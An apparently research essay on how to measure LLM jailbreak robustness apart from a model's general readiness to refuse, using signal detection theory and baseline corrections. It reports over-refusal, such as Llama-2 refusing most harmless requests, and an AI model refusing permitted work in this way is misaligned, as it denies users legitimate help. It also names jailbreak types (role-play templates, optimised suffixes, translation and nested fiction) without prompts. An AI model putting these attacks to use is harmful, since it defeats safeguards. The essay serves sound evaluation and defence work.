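# Separating jailbreak robustness from a model's general tendency to refuse

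## What attack success rates measure, and what they leave out

Companies that release chat models train them to refuse harmful requests, such as a request to write a phishing email. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Researchers have published many jailbreaks and defences since 2023, and they mostly score both by attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers when the jailbreak is used. A low ASR can mean that a model recognises harmful requests well, but a model that refuses many requests of all kinds, including harmless ones, will also tend to have a low ASR, so researchers can't tell from ASR alone which kind of model they have tested.

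An early benchmark, *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024), illustrates the problem. It tested four jailbreaks on Llama-2-7B, a chat model from Meta, and on Vicuna-13B, which academic researchers had fine-tuned from Llama weights. Llama-2 then had a reputation for resisting jailbreaks. Its 7B and 13B versions had the two lowest average ASRs of the 33 models tested in *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024). *JailbreakBench* used 100 harmful requests for the attacks and also sent both models 100 harmless ones.

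| Measurement | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, a second model rewrites the request | 0% | 69% |
| ASR, an optimiser adds a string of characters | 3% | 80% |
| ASR, a fixed role-play template | 0% | 90% |
| ASR, a hand-tuned template plus random search | 90% | 89% |
| Harmless requests refused | over 60% | 9% |

Under the rewriting, character-string and role-play attacks, Llama-2 appears nearly immune and Vicuna highly vulnerable. But Llama-2 also refused most of a set of harmless requests, each on the same topic as a harmful one. For example, one harmful request is for a business model for a fake charity, and its harmless counterpart is for a description of businesses that illegally used charitable donations. Some of Llama-2's resistance to attacks may therefore come from a readiness to refuse anything near a sensitive topic, and the attack success rates don't show how much.

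I would not give the 60% figure too much weight, and neither do Chao and colleagues, who offer the refusal test as a quick sanity check and concede that providers might disagree about some of the requests. The test uses harmless requests on sensitive topics, so the figure overstates how often Llama-2 refused ordinary ones. Llama-2's caution was also a limited defence, since the template with random search still succeeded on 90% of requests.

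### How testers compute the number

A tester starts with a harmful request set, a list of things that a model ought not to help with. Compiling one takes some care, because many alarming requests have innocent uses. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 510 harmful behaviours for their benchmark and went through the candidates several times to remove or alter those that people might plausibly want for benign reasons, such as writing encryption functions, which serve security software as well as ransomware. The tester then applies the jailbreak to each request, sends the result to the model and passes the response to a judge: a person, a rule or another model that decides whether the response counts as harmful compliance. In symbols, for *n* requests,

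$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i)),\,P_i\big),$$

where $P_i$ is a harmful request, $\tau$ is the change that the jailbreak makes to it, $L$ is the model, and the judge $J$ returns 1 for compliance and 0 otherwise.

The ASR depends heavily on the judge $J$. The crudest judges look for stock refusal phrases and count any response without one as a success. When Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the labels of three human experts on 300 examples, a judge of this type agreed with the humans 56.0% of the time, against 90.7% for Llama-3-70B with a suitable prompt. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Its mean ASR over three models was 96.0% with phrase matching and 2.7% with a judge that graded how specific and convincing the answers were.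 Much of the gap arose from responses that only translated the request back into English, as did 31 of the 50 Vicuna responses they reviewed.

Better judges still make mistakes, and the mistakes can pass for differences between models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

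$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. It errs in different directions on the two, however, and the expected ASRs come out at 46% and 60%. The same formula has an awkward consequence for very cautious models. At a true rate of zero, the whole of the measured ASR is judge error.

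An ASR also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. It is usually the share of requests, rather than attempts, that succeed, and many testers count a request as successful if any one of several attempts works. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has roughly a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts.

### Baseline compliance and benign refusal

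An ASR leaves out two further quantities. Baseline compliance is the share of the same harmful requests that the model answers without a jailbreak, which is given by the formula with $\tau$ removed. The benign refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

Researchers can measure baseline compliance by running the same requests without an attack, under the same judge and settings. On 50 harmful requests, with the judge that graded specificity, Nguyen and colleagues found a baseline of 0% for Llama 2-7B, 0% for Qwen3-8B and 24% for Vicuna-7B. Two well-known attacks each scored 34% against Vicuna in the same test, only 10 percentage points above its baseline. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), an industry consortium's test of eight open-weight models, reports a similar pattern in its aggregate figures. The models gave unsafe responses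 to 11.08% of plain requests and 18.65% of attacked ones, so the rate without an attack was about three-fifths of the rate with one.

The baseline run, which uses unchanged requests, also has to allow as many attempts as the attack. Llama 2's baseline rose from 0% to 50% when Nguyen and colleagues sent each unchanged request 100 times, used a scoring model to pick one response, and counted the request as answered if that response passed the judge. Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request, so the 50% probably overstates how well repeated asking works. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) allowed ten attempts per request for commercial models. Baseline compliance in their July tests was still zero for 34 of 40 combinations of model, subject and request set, and the highest value was 7 requests out of 36. They separately recorded how often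 a filter blocked a request before the model generated anything, since users of commercial systems encounter both filter blocks and refusals by the model.

A safe model can have a high baseline if some of the test requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests for which an earlier study had reported baselines from 31% for Llama 2 7B to 52% for Vicuna 7B. They found that many were innocuous, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering such requests is not a failure, and a jailbreak that "succeeds" on them has not bypassed any safeguard. MLCommons, the consortium behind the benchmark of Maple and colleagues, likewise says that testers need requests that models refuse without a jailbreak before they can find out whether a jailbreak works.

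Measuring the benign refusal rate requires new data, namely responses to a set of harmless requests, and a judge that detects refusals. Detecting refusals is a different task from detecting harm, and Chao and colleagues used a separate model for each. How informative the rate is depends largely on the choice of requests. Nearly every model will answer a question about cooking pasta, so a set of such questions would give nearly every model a rate close to zero. Requests that share a topic or vocabulary with harmful ones are more informative, but they lead to disputes about which of them are harmless.

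Even a well-chosen set of harmless requests can miss one kind of over-refusal. Maple and colleagues point out that a developer may train a system to recognise the characteristics of a jailbreak and reject any prompt that has them, whatever it asks for. Testers can detect this only by putting harmless requests into the same form as the jailbreak and checking whether the system refuses them.

### Three ways for the rate to fall

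Suppose a developer modifies a model and its ASR drops from 40% to 20%. Any of three changes could produce this drop. The model may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The jailbreak may have become less effective at making harmful requests look acceptable, while the model is no better at telling harmful from harmless requests without a jailbreak. Or the model may simply refuse more, as if the developer had lowered its threshold for refusing, so that it now refuses some jailbreak attempts it used to answer, along with some harmless requests.

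Maple and colleagues write that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". A model that refuses every request, for example, has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero but cannot tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

Three of the five larger models that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. The models might be robust to the attacks, but they may instead have failed to understand the altered prompts or refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks. The judge or the generation settings could also have produced the result. Maple and colleagues leave the matter open, and I think they are right to, since rates of unsafe responses cannot show which explanation is correct.

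Anyone who acts on the number needs to know which of these has happened. MLCommons lists developers, organisations that deploy AI systems and security researchers among the intended users of its jailbreak scores. Each group could make different mistakes.

A developer choosing a defence risks paying for security with the model's usefulness and not noticing. Here *JailbreakBench* supplies a good example of what a second measurement buys. One of the defences in it, Erase-and-Check, deletes parts of a prompt and checks what is left for harmful content. On Vicuna it cut the ASR of the rewriting attack from 69% to 0% and that of the role-play template from 90% to 1%. Because Chao and colleagues had also measured refusals of harmless requests, and found no substantial rise under the defences they tested, a developer has some reason to think the filter was doing more than refusing across the board.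 (Only some reason: they replayed prompts that had worked on the undefended model, and an attacker who adapted to the filter might do better.)

A buyer who chooses a model by its attack success rate (ASR) alone may not discover how often it refuses until the model is in use. Imagine a bank that wants a model for its fraud team, whose staff ask about phishing and forged documents all day. If the bank had chosen between the two models compared in 2024 by their ASRs on the rewriting attack, it would have picked Llama-2, and then found that the model refused many of the team's questions. A company that wanted a homework helper for young children might be quite happy with the same model. Both buyers would see the same ASR, although the refusals would matter much more to the bank.

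Researchers usually report a lower ASR as evidence that a method has improved safeguards, but the ASR can also fall because the model refuses more requests in general. Some recent papers provide the data needed to rule this out. *TERM* (2026) proposes a defence that works while the model is running, and plots the share of attacks stopped against the share of harmless requests refused for its own method, seven other defences and the undefended model. Its method stopped the largest share of attacks and refused the smallest share of harmless requests on all three models tested. If those measurements hold up, a greater readiness to refuse cannot explain the result, because the method refused fewer harmless requests than the defences it beat.

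Often the system with the lower ASR also has the higher benign refusal rate, as Llama 2 did, so a fair comparison needs a correction. One option is adjustment, which accounts for the harmful requests a model already answers with no attack. MLCommons publishes an adjusted figure called the Resilience Gap. The other is matching, which sets two systems to the same benign refusal rate before attacking them. Adjustment is much easier because it uses requests the tester already has, but it does little for a model whose baseline compliance is zero. Llama 2 had a single-attempt baseline of zero in the test by Nguyen and colleagues, and most of the commercial results of Timm and colleagues are also at zero. A zero baseline doesn't distinguish a model that only just refuses plain harmful requests from one that would also refuse half of the harmless ones.

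## How a greater readiness to refuse lowers attack success

A threshold model of refusal shows how a developer can cut a model's ASR without improving its recognition of harm. Suppose every request has a refusal score, which is high when the request looks like something the model should refuse, and the model refuses whenever the score exceeds a threshold, *t*. Harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. For example, a toxicology student's question about poisons may score higher than a vaguely worded request for help with a fraud. Wherever the developer sets the threshold, the model will refuse some harmless requests or answer some harmful ones, and usually both.

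A jailbreak lowers a harmful request's refusal score by changing the request's form but not what it asks for. If the score falls below *t*, the model answers. The attack shift is the size of that fall, in standard deviations of the refusal score.

### Two models that differ only in their threshold

This example uses invented numbers. Harmless requests have a mean score of 0 and harmful requests a mean of 3. A jailbreak lowers the harmful requests' mean to 1.5, so the attack shift is 1.5. Scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Model A refuses requests that score above a threshold of 1.5, and Model B uses a threshold of 0.5. The models are otherwise identical and give any request the same score.

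Each rate is the fraction of a normal distribution on one side of the threshold. Model A's threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for harmless requests, and 6.7% of the distribution lies beyond that point, so A refuses 6.7% of harmless requests. The threshold is also 1.5 standard deviations below the mean for plain harmful requests, so A answers 6.7% of those. The jailbreak moves the harmful mean onto the threshold, so half of the attacks succeed. The table gives the same calculation for Model B and for two more extreme thresholds.

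| Threshold *t* | Benign refusal rate | Baseline compliance | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 30.9% | 84.1% |
| 1.5 (Model A) | 6.7% | 6.7% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 (Model B) | 30.9% | 0.6% | 15.9% |
| −0.5 | 69.1% | 0.02% | 2.3% |

Model B's ASR is less than a third of Model A's. Anyone who saw only the ASRs would probably credit B's developer with much better safety training, although the models differ only in their threshold.

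Write $\Phi(x)$ for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$, $D$ for the distance between the harmless and harmful means, and $s$ for the attack shift. Then

$$\text{benign refusal rate} = \Phi(-t), \qquad \text{baseline compliance} = \Phi(t - D), \qquad \text{ASR} = \Phi(t - D + s).$$

The ASR falls if the model discriminates better ($D$ grows), the attack is weaker ($s$ shrinks) or the model is readier to refuse ($t$ drops). Any of these could explain a fall from 40% to 20%. A tester with only the ASR has one equation and three unknowns. The benign refusal rate determines $t$, and baseline compliance then determines $D$, so the tester can solve the ASR equation for $s$.

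### Signal detection theory

Psychologists have used signal detection theory to deal with this problem for decades. It applies whenever someone has to sort cases into two kinds and might lean towards one answer. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of juries. How a judge defines reasonable doubt affects how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. The conviction rate alone could not separate jurors' willingness to convict from their ability to judge guilt.

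Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply the theory to refusals. A harmful request is the "signal" and a refusal is the "yes" response. The hit rate, $H$, is then the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate, $FA$, is the benign refusal rate. Two quantities follow:

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(FA)\,].$$

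The function $z$, the inverse of $\Phi$, takes a share and returns the point on a standard normal distribution with that share below it. For example, $z(50\%)$ is 0, $z(93.3\%)$ is 1.5 and $z(6.7\%)$ is −1.5. The same change in percentage points changes $z$ more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.25, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.76, because cases are sparse in the tail and the threshold has to move further to include more of them.

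Discriminability, $d'$, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the distance from the threshold to the point where the two curves cross, and a negative value means the model leans towards refusing. Model A refuses 93.3% of plain harmful requests and 6.7% of harmless ones, so its $d'$ is 1.5 − (−1.5) = 3 and its $c$ is 0. Model B refuses 99.4% and 30.9%, so its $d'$ is 2.5 − (−0.5) = 3 and its $c$ is −1. These values match the example's setup, in which the models have equal discriminability and thresholds one standard deviation apart.

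Under attack, the hit rate is one minus the ASR, which is 50% for A and 84.1% for B. This gives a $d'$ of 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 for A and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for B. The jailbreak has halved each model's discriminability, and the two models have the same $d'$ despite B's lower ASR.

The criterion $c$ can change under attack even when a model's threshold does not. When the jailbreak lowers the harmful scores, the point where the curves cross also falls, from 1.5 to 0.75. This raises Model A's $c$ from 0 to 0.75 and Model B's from −1 to −0.25, although both thresholds stay the same. A tester who compared $c$ with and without the attack could wrongly conclude that the jailbreak had made both models more willing to answer all requests. The benign refusal rate on ordinary prompts avoids this problem because it depends only on the threshold and the harmless requests.

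Stanislaw and Todorov list subtracting the benign refusal rate from the refusal rate on harmful requests, without the $z$ function, among the measures that mix up the two quantities. The difference makes A look better on plain requests (86.6 percentage points, against 68.5 for B) and B look better under attack (53.3, against 43.3 for A), but both rankings are artefacts of the thresholds.

### Is refusing more a kind of robustness?

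Model B is harder to break than Model A. It stops 84% of the jailbreaks, compared with half for A. It also withstands stronger attacks. Half of the attacks succeed once the shift reaches the distance from the harmful mean to the threshold, which is 1.5 for A and 2.5 for B. Anyone who cares only about keeping harmful answers from attackers should prefer B, because for that purpose it doesn't matter why an attack fails.

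A's developer could get the same protection as B by lowering A's threshold to 0.5, but A would then also refuse 30.9% of harmless requests. A third model, C, keeps A's threshold of 1.5 but places harmful requests at a mean of 4. The same jailbreak lowers that mean to 2.5, which gives C an ASR of 15.9%, the same as B's. For both B and C, half of the attacks succeed only when the jailbreak shifts the mean by 2.5. The two models are equally robust in absolute terms, but C is more robust at a given benign refusal rate. C refuses only 6.7% of harmless requests, and A's developer could not match both that rate and C's ASR by moving the threshold.

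Absolute robustness matters to someone deciding whether a particular model is safe enough to release. A claim that a defence or training method works depends on robustness at a given benign refusal rate, since a developer who only wanted more refusals would not need a new method. Papers on defences mostly claim that a method works, but an attack success rate alone supports only a claim about absolute robustness.

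Whether extra refusals are worthwhile depends on how common attacks are and what attackers would get from them. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests are jailbreak attempts and the rest are harmless. Going from A's threshold to B's would stop about 34 more attacks and refuse about 2,390 more harmless requests, or roughly 70 for each attack stopped. Many developers would reject that tradeoff if the attacks sought phishing emails but readily accept it if they sought help with a biological weapon.

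A lower threshold for refusing also protects less against attackers who adapt than against those who don't. Some attacks keep changing a prompt until it works, and a lower threshold makes that search longer. Llama-2's readiness to refuse, for example, did little against an attack that combined a prompt template with random search.

The reply to B's defender assumes that developers can move a threshold without changing discriminability. The best direct evidence comes from a related problem, deciding when to use a tool. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 open models whether a particular tool would help in a particular situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and computed the right answers by rule. They then steered some of the models by adding a fixed vector to their internal activations as they ran, which shifted the threshold (the paper's "criterion").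 When they trained four models to imitate their own steered copies, the shift became permanent, with no significant change in discriminability (the paper's "sensitivity"). Two models in an outside test of tool use also behaved much like A and B. Their balanced accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool and the other called it on most examples.

Those experiments concern readiness to act, and the results might differ for harmful requests. On refusal itself, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, that adding one vector to the activations of open chat models made them refuse harmless instructions, such as a request to list the health benefits of yoga. Gupta and Tanwisuth report that system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, move the criterion more than discriminability.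 Even a change of model generation can look like a change of criterion. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of when AI agents hold back from acting, two generations of DeepSeek models differed in criterion but hardly at all in $d'$.

Some methods of shifting the criterion also change discriminability. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small models on factual questions and found that a cautious system prompt moved the criterion by at most 0.11 but lowered discriminability by 0.11 to 0.25. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, altered both. So A's developer could probably get close to B, but might lose a little discriminability, depending on the method.

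### When the spreads are unequal

$d'$ is independent of the threshold only if both sets of scores are normally distributed and have the same standard deviation. Stanislaw and Todorov call the second condition particularly suspect and point out that yes-or-no responses cannot test either condition. A single pair of rates always fits the equal-spread model perfectly, because the model has two unknowns and the tester has two numbers. Testing the conditions requires hit and false-alarm rates at several thresholds, or responses on a graded scale. If the scores are normal, plotting $z(H)$ against $z(FA)$ gives a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation of the harmless scores divided by that of the harmful ones, so a slope of 1 means the standard deviations are equal.

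Cacioli measured such slopes over 168,000 trials, treating correct answers as the signal and the probability the model assigned to its own answer as the score. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, temperature and question set, and mostly between 0.52 and 0.84. At the low end, scores for correct answers were spread nearly twice as widely as scores for wrong ones. Slopes for the two chat models were further from 1 than those for the base model, which had no instruction training. People's internal signals in perception experiments also often vary more when the target is present than when it is absent, according to *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*.

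None of this measures refusals. Cacioli's results give good reason to doubt that the spreads are equal in language models, but they don't settle whether harmful or harmless requests would vary more, and the direction of the error in $d'$ depends on which does. Suppose that plain harmful requests keep their mean of 3 but have a standard deviation of 1.67, for a slope of 0.6. Then $d'$ is 2.4 at A's threshold and 2.0 at B's, so a developer who had only lowered the threshold would seem to have made the model worse at discriminating. If harmful requests instead have a standard deviation of 0.6, the two values are 4.0 and 4.7, and the extra refusals would look like better discrimination. That could happen on a benchmark whose harmful requests are all blatant and whose harmless ones range from recipes to questions about explosives.

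In general, the false difference in $d'$ equals the difference in threshold multiplied by one minus the slope. It is zero when two models refuse harmless requests at the same rate and grows as their rates diverge. A modest gap in $d'$ is therefore weaker evidence of a real difference when the models differ more in refusal propensity, which is also when testers most need a correction.

Collecting more data does not help. In *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026) simulated memory experiments in which two conditions had the same sensitivity but different criteria. They ran 1,962 scenarios 10,000 times each and counted how often each measure falsely showed a significant difference in sensitivity. With unequal spreads, $d'$ did so more often than the 5% expected by chance, and the rate rose with the number of participants and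 trials. Corrected Recognition, which subtracts the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, also failed. They cite earlier simulations where the rate of false findings reached 100%, so a wrong result would replicate every time. A refusal benchmark with thousands of prompts could produce the same error with a very narrow confidence interval.

Their remedy is a measure that allows for the slope, $S$:

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+S^2}}\;\big[\,z(H) - S\,z(FA)\,\big].$$

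In the example with a slope of 0.6, $d_a$ is 2.18 at both thresholds. But $S$ has to be estimated from data. Levi and colleagues required at least three pairs of rates in each condition, and found that using a typical value of $S$ from earlier studies worked only under narrow conditions. They also found that $d_a$ itself was misleading when the scores were not normally distributed. Few refusal benchmarks report more than one pair of rates per model. Gupta and Tanwisuth have several pairs for each model, one for each type of system prompt, but they assume equal spreads and say that their fitted curves are not sweeps of a threshold.

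### Is there a single refusal score?

The threshold model also assumes that one number decides whether a model refuses. Arditi and colleagues' result supported this assumption, since one vector per model was enough to control refusal in 13 open models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, from safety refusals to refusals over missing information or abilities, and finds a distinct direction in the activations for each. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals. A single score is therefore a tolerable simplification for measuring behaviour, even though refusal involves more than one direction internally.

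*Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of safety in many languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues in 2025 that found separate directions for harmfulness and for refusal. Under some jailbreaks, the internal signal of harmfulness remained and only the refusal signal fell. The threshold model still describes the behaviour in these cases, because the refusal score drops, but the attack shift does not measure how innocent the request had come to look. A developer who responded by training the model to recognise more kinds of harm might be trying to fix a part that already worked.

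Commercial systems fit the assumption even less well, because many put a separate filter in front of the model. The filter has its own score and threshold, and a jailbreak may lower the filter's score or the model's without changing the other. A single $d'$ can still usefully summarise the whole system's behaviour, but a change in it does not indicate which part changed.

The formulas also treat every response as either a refusal or an answer. Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted responses into six types and found that about a third were requests for clarification, which their signal detection analysis counts as non-refusals. But a model that asks "What do you need this for?" has not given the attacker anything. Subtracting the hit rate from one therefore does not give the ASR in such an analysis, although it does in the illustration.

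### Attacks that work on some requests and not others

In the example, the jailbreak lowers every harmful score by exactly 1.5, but real attacks are more uneven. A role-play framing might greatly lower the score of a request to write threats and have no effect on a request for a chemical recipe. In an extreme case, the jailbreak lowers half of the harmful scores by 3 and leaves the other half unchanged, so the average shift is still 1.5. Model A's ASR stays at 50%. Model B's rises to 34.9%, more than double the earlier figure, because the affected requests now have scores like those of harmless ones, and B refuses only 31% of them even with its lower threshold.

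This weakens the case for extra refusal as protection, since a lower threshold reduces attack success much less when the attack is uneven. The unevenness also distorts $d'$, which under attack is now 1.5 for A and 0.9 for B, although the attack moved the same requests by the same amounts in both. A tester could reasonably report the ASR for each category of harm alongside the average, since a large gap between categories would suggest that a single shift describes the attack poorly.

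Attacks can also raise scores. The three models that gave fewer unsafe responses under attack in Maple and colleagues' study would have a negative attack shift here. If a model reacts to the form of the jailbreak, $FA$ should be measured on wrapped benign prompts, which are harmless requests put into that same form, because the rate on ordinary prompts would not include refusals caused by the form.

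### Rates of exactly 0% or 100%

Cautious models often refuse every harmful request in a test, and $z(100\%)$ is infinite. The usual remedy, which Gupta and Tanwisuth adopt, is the log-linear correction. It adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests before dividing:

$$H = \frac{\text{refusals} + 0.5}{\text{requests} + 1}.$$

The same correction applies to the false-alarm rate. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a more common remedy, which is to adjust only the rates that are exactly 0 or 1, and they use it in their worked example. They note that it gives biased measures of sensitivity and may be less satisfactory than the log-linear correction.

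The correction makes the calculation possible, but the score for a perfect record then depends on the size of the test. A model that refuses every harmful request gets a $z(H)$ of 2.21 on 36 requests, 2.58 on 100 and 3.29 on 1,000. Two models with identical behaviour can therefore differ by a full unit of $d'$ because one was tested on more requests. The smallest request set that Gupta and Tanwisuth use to compare all their models has 8 unsafe and 20 safe requests, and a model that made no errors in a single pass would get a $d'$ of only 3.6.

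By the same arithmetic, a baseline compliance of zero is hard to interpret because models with very different refusal rates on harmless requests can both produce it. Model B answers 0.6% of plain harmful requests, so it has about an 80% chance of answering none in a test of 36. A model with a threshold of −0.5 would almost certainly answer none too, but it refuses 69% of harmless requests, compared with 31% for B.

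## Adjusting attack success for compliance without an attack

Two models can have nearly the same ASR and very different baselines. Nguyen and colleagues tested a jailbreak that places a request inside several layers of fiction. Its ASR was 30% on Llama 2-7B and 32% on Vicuna-7B. Without the jailbreak, Llama 2 answered none of the same 50 requests and Vicuna answered 24%, so the jailbreak added 30 percentage points on Llama 2 and only 8 on Vicuna. Subtraction is one of at least five ways to correct for the baseline, and these methods can rank the same models in opposite orders.

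### Five corrections

In the formulas below, $a$ is the ASR and $b$ is baseline compliance on the same requests. The last column applies each formula to Vicuna's 32% and 24%.

| Correction | Formula | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | $a - b$ | 8 points |
| Ratio | $a / b$ | 1.3 |
| Refused-only rate | ASR on the requests that the model refused when asked plainly | needs the result for each request |
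| Abbott's formula | $(a - b)/(1 - b)$ | 10.5% |
| z-shift | $z(a) - z(b)$ | 0.24 |

The difference is the number of extra harmful answers that a jailbreak produces per 100 requests. A tester who uses it to measure an attack's strength has to assume that the attack would add the same number of points to any baseline. That can't hold near the top of the scale, because a model that already answers 90% of the requests has only 10 points left to gain.

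The ratio assumes that an attack multiplies compliance by a fixed factor. This assumption also fails at high baselines, since an attack that triples a baseline of 10% cannot triple one of 40%, which would exceed 100%. The ratio is undefined at a baseline of zero and unstable just above it. If a model answers one plain request in 100 and then two in a rerun, the ratio halves even if compliance under attack stays the same.

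The refused-only rate is the ASR computed only on requests that the model refuses when asked without an attack. It excludes the other requests because nobody needs a jailbreak for a request the model already answers. Calculating it requires the result for each request, which many papers do not publish, and assumes that one run without an attack is enough to identify the requests a model refuses.

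Abbott's formula comes from toxicology. Some insects in a pesticide trial would have died anyway, and the formula estimates what share of the rest the pesticide killed. For jailbreaks, it estimates how often an attack gets a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, using only the overall compliance rates with and without the attack.

The refused-only rate and Abbott's formula therefore aim at the same quantity, and they agree if the attack never turns an answer into a refusal. To see why, let $q$ be the refused-only rate and $r$ the share of plainly answered requests that the model refuses under attack. The ASR then has two parts, the old answers that survive and the new ones:

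$$a = b(1 - r) + (1 - b)\,q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{a - b}{1 - b} + \frac{b\,r}{1 - b}.$$

When $r$ is zero, the last term vanishes and the refused-only rate equals the result of Abbott's formula. Otherwise the refused-only rate is higher. For example, Vicuna answered 12 of the 50 requests without an attack and 16 under attack. If the 16 include all of the original 12, the jailbreak worked on 4 of the 38 requests Vicuna had refused, or 10.5%. If Vicuna answered only 9 of the original 12 under attack, the jailbreak must have worked on 7 of the 38, or 18.4%.

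Random variation in a model's responses also makes the refused-only rate differ from the result of Abbott's formula. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering each of 100 requests every time a tester sends it. In a plain run, the model refuses about 80. If the tester sends those 80 again, still without a jailbreak, the model will answer about 16, so the refused-only rate is 20% for an "attack" that does nothing. Abbott's formula gives zero, because the model answers 20% of all requests with or without the "attack". A tester who prefers the refused-only rate can avoid the problem by running each plain request several times and keeping only those that the model refuses consistently.

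The z-shift converts both rates to points on a normal curve and takes the difference between them. In the threshold model of the previous section, baseline compliance is $\Phi(t - D)$ and the ASR is $\Phi(t - D + s)$, so the threshold $t$ and the distance $D$ between harmful and harmless requests cancel, and the z-shift equals the attack shift $s$. This holds if refusal scores for harmful requests follow a normal distribution and the attack moves them all equally, leaving their spread unchanged. Unlike $d'$, the z-shift does not need harmful and harmless scores to have the same spread, because both of its rates come from harmful requests.

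### The corrections on Models A and B

Models A and B from the previous section differ only in their threshold for refusing, and the same jailbreak moves harmful requests equally far in both. A correction that removed the effect of refusal propensity would give them the same value. The table also includes the two more extreme thresholds. (All values use unrounded rates.)

| Threshold | Baseline | ASR | Difference | Ratio | Abbott | z-shift |
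|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 30.9% | 84.1% | 53.3 | 2.7 | 77.1% | 1.5 |
| 1.5 (Model A) | 6.7% | 50.0% | 43.3 | 7.5 | 46.4% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 (Model B) | 0.6% | 15.9% | 15.2 | 26 | 15.3% | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.02% | 2.3% | 2.3 | 98 | 2.3% | 1.5 |

Only the z-shift is equal for A and B. The difference and Abbott's formula still make B look about three times as robust as A, which is hardly an improvement on the raw ASRs. The refused-only rate would equal Abbott's value here, because the jailbreak lowers every score and so never turns an answer into a refusal.

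The ratio reverses the order and makes B look like the weaker model, because the jailbreak multiplies B's compliance by 26 and A's by only 7.5. A developer promoting either model could therefore find a correction that favoured it.

The other corrections fail because baseline compliance depends on the threshold. When a developer lowers the threshold, the ASR and the baseline both fall. The baseline is further out in the tail of the curve, so it falls by a larger factor but by fewer percentage points. The ratio of ASR to baseline therefore rises and the difference between them shrinks, even though the attack has not changed.

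The z-shift is also misleading when an attack affects some requests more than others. If the jailbreak lowers the scores of half the harmful requests by 3 and leaves the rest unchanged, A's ASR is still 50% but B's is 34.9%. The z-shifts are then 1.5 for A and 2.1 for B, even though the attack changed both models' scores by the same amount.

More fundamentally, none of the five corrections can show whether a model resists attacks because it discriminates well between harmful and harmless requests or because it refuses a lot. Model C from the previous section keeps A's threshold but separates the two kinds of request more widely. Its baseline of 0.6% and ASR of 15.9% are the same as B's, so any formula that uses only these two rates must give B and C the same result. Yet B refuses 31% of harmless requests and C refuses 7%. Adjustment can estimate how far an attack moved a model's responses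 to harmful requests, but a tester who wants to know why the model resists attacks also has to measure refusals of harmless requests.

### A published ratio index

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicJR*, publish an index that looks like a ratio correction. Their benchmark covers jailbreaks in 12 South Asian languages, and they define a Refusal Robustness Index as

$$\text{RRI} = 1 - \frac{\text{JSR}_{\text{attack}}}{\text{JSR}_{\text{benign}}},$$

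where JSR stands for jailbreak success rate. A reader might take the two rates for ASR and baseline compliance. In fact both come from harmless prompts, built from passages of Wikipedia. The numerator is the share that a model answers when the prompt has the form of a jailbreak, and the denominator is the share it answers when the prompt is plain. Harmful requests form a separate part of the benchmark and do not enter the index.

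Pattnayak and Chowdhuri interpret a high score as refusal that holds up under pressure. By their definition, a model scores zero if it answers every harmless prompt, both plain and wrapped to look like a jailbreak. A positive score means that it refuses the wrapped prompts more often. Grok-4 had the highest overall score, 0.30, so it answered the wrapped prompts about 30% less often than the plain ones. That is robustness if a model should reject anything in the form of a jailbreak, but over-refusal if it should judge a request by its content.

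A negative score means that the model refuses plain harmless prompts more often than wrapped ones. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest score, −2.7. It refused 92% of the plain harmless prompts, which made the denominator tiny. In these tests, models had to return a structured reply stating whether they refused, complied or abstained. When they could reply in ordinary text, Llama 3.3 refused none of the plain harmless prompts and its score was zero. The index thus measured the effect of the reply format on over-refusal more than any resistance to attack. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri note that languages with more over-refusal tend to have more negative scores.

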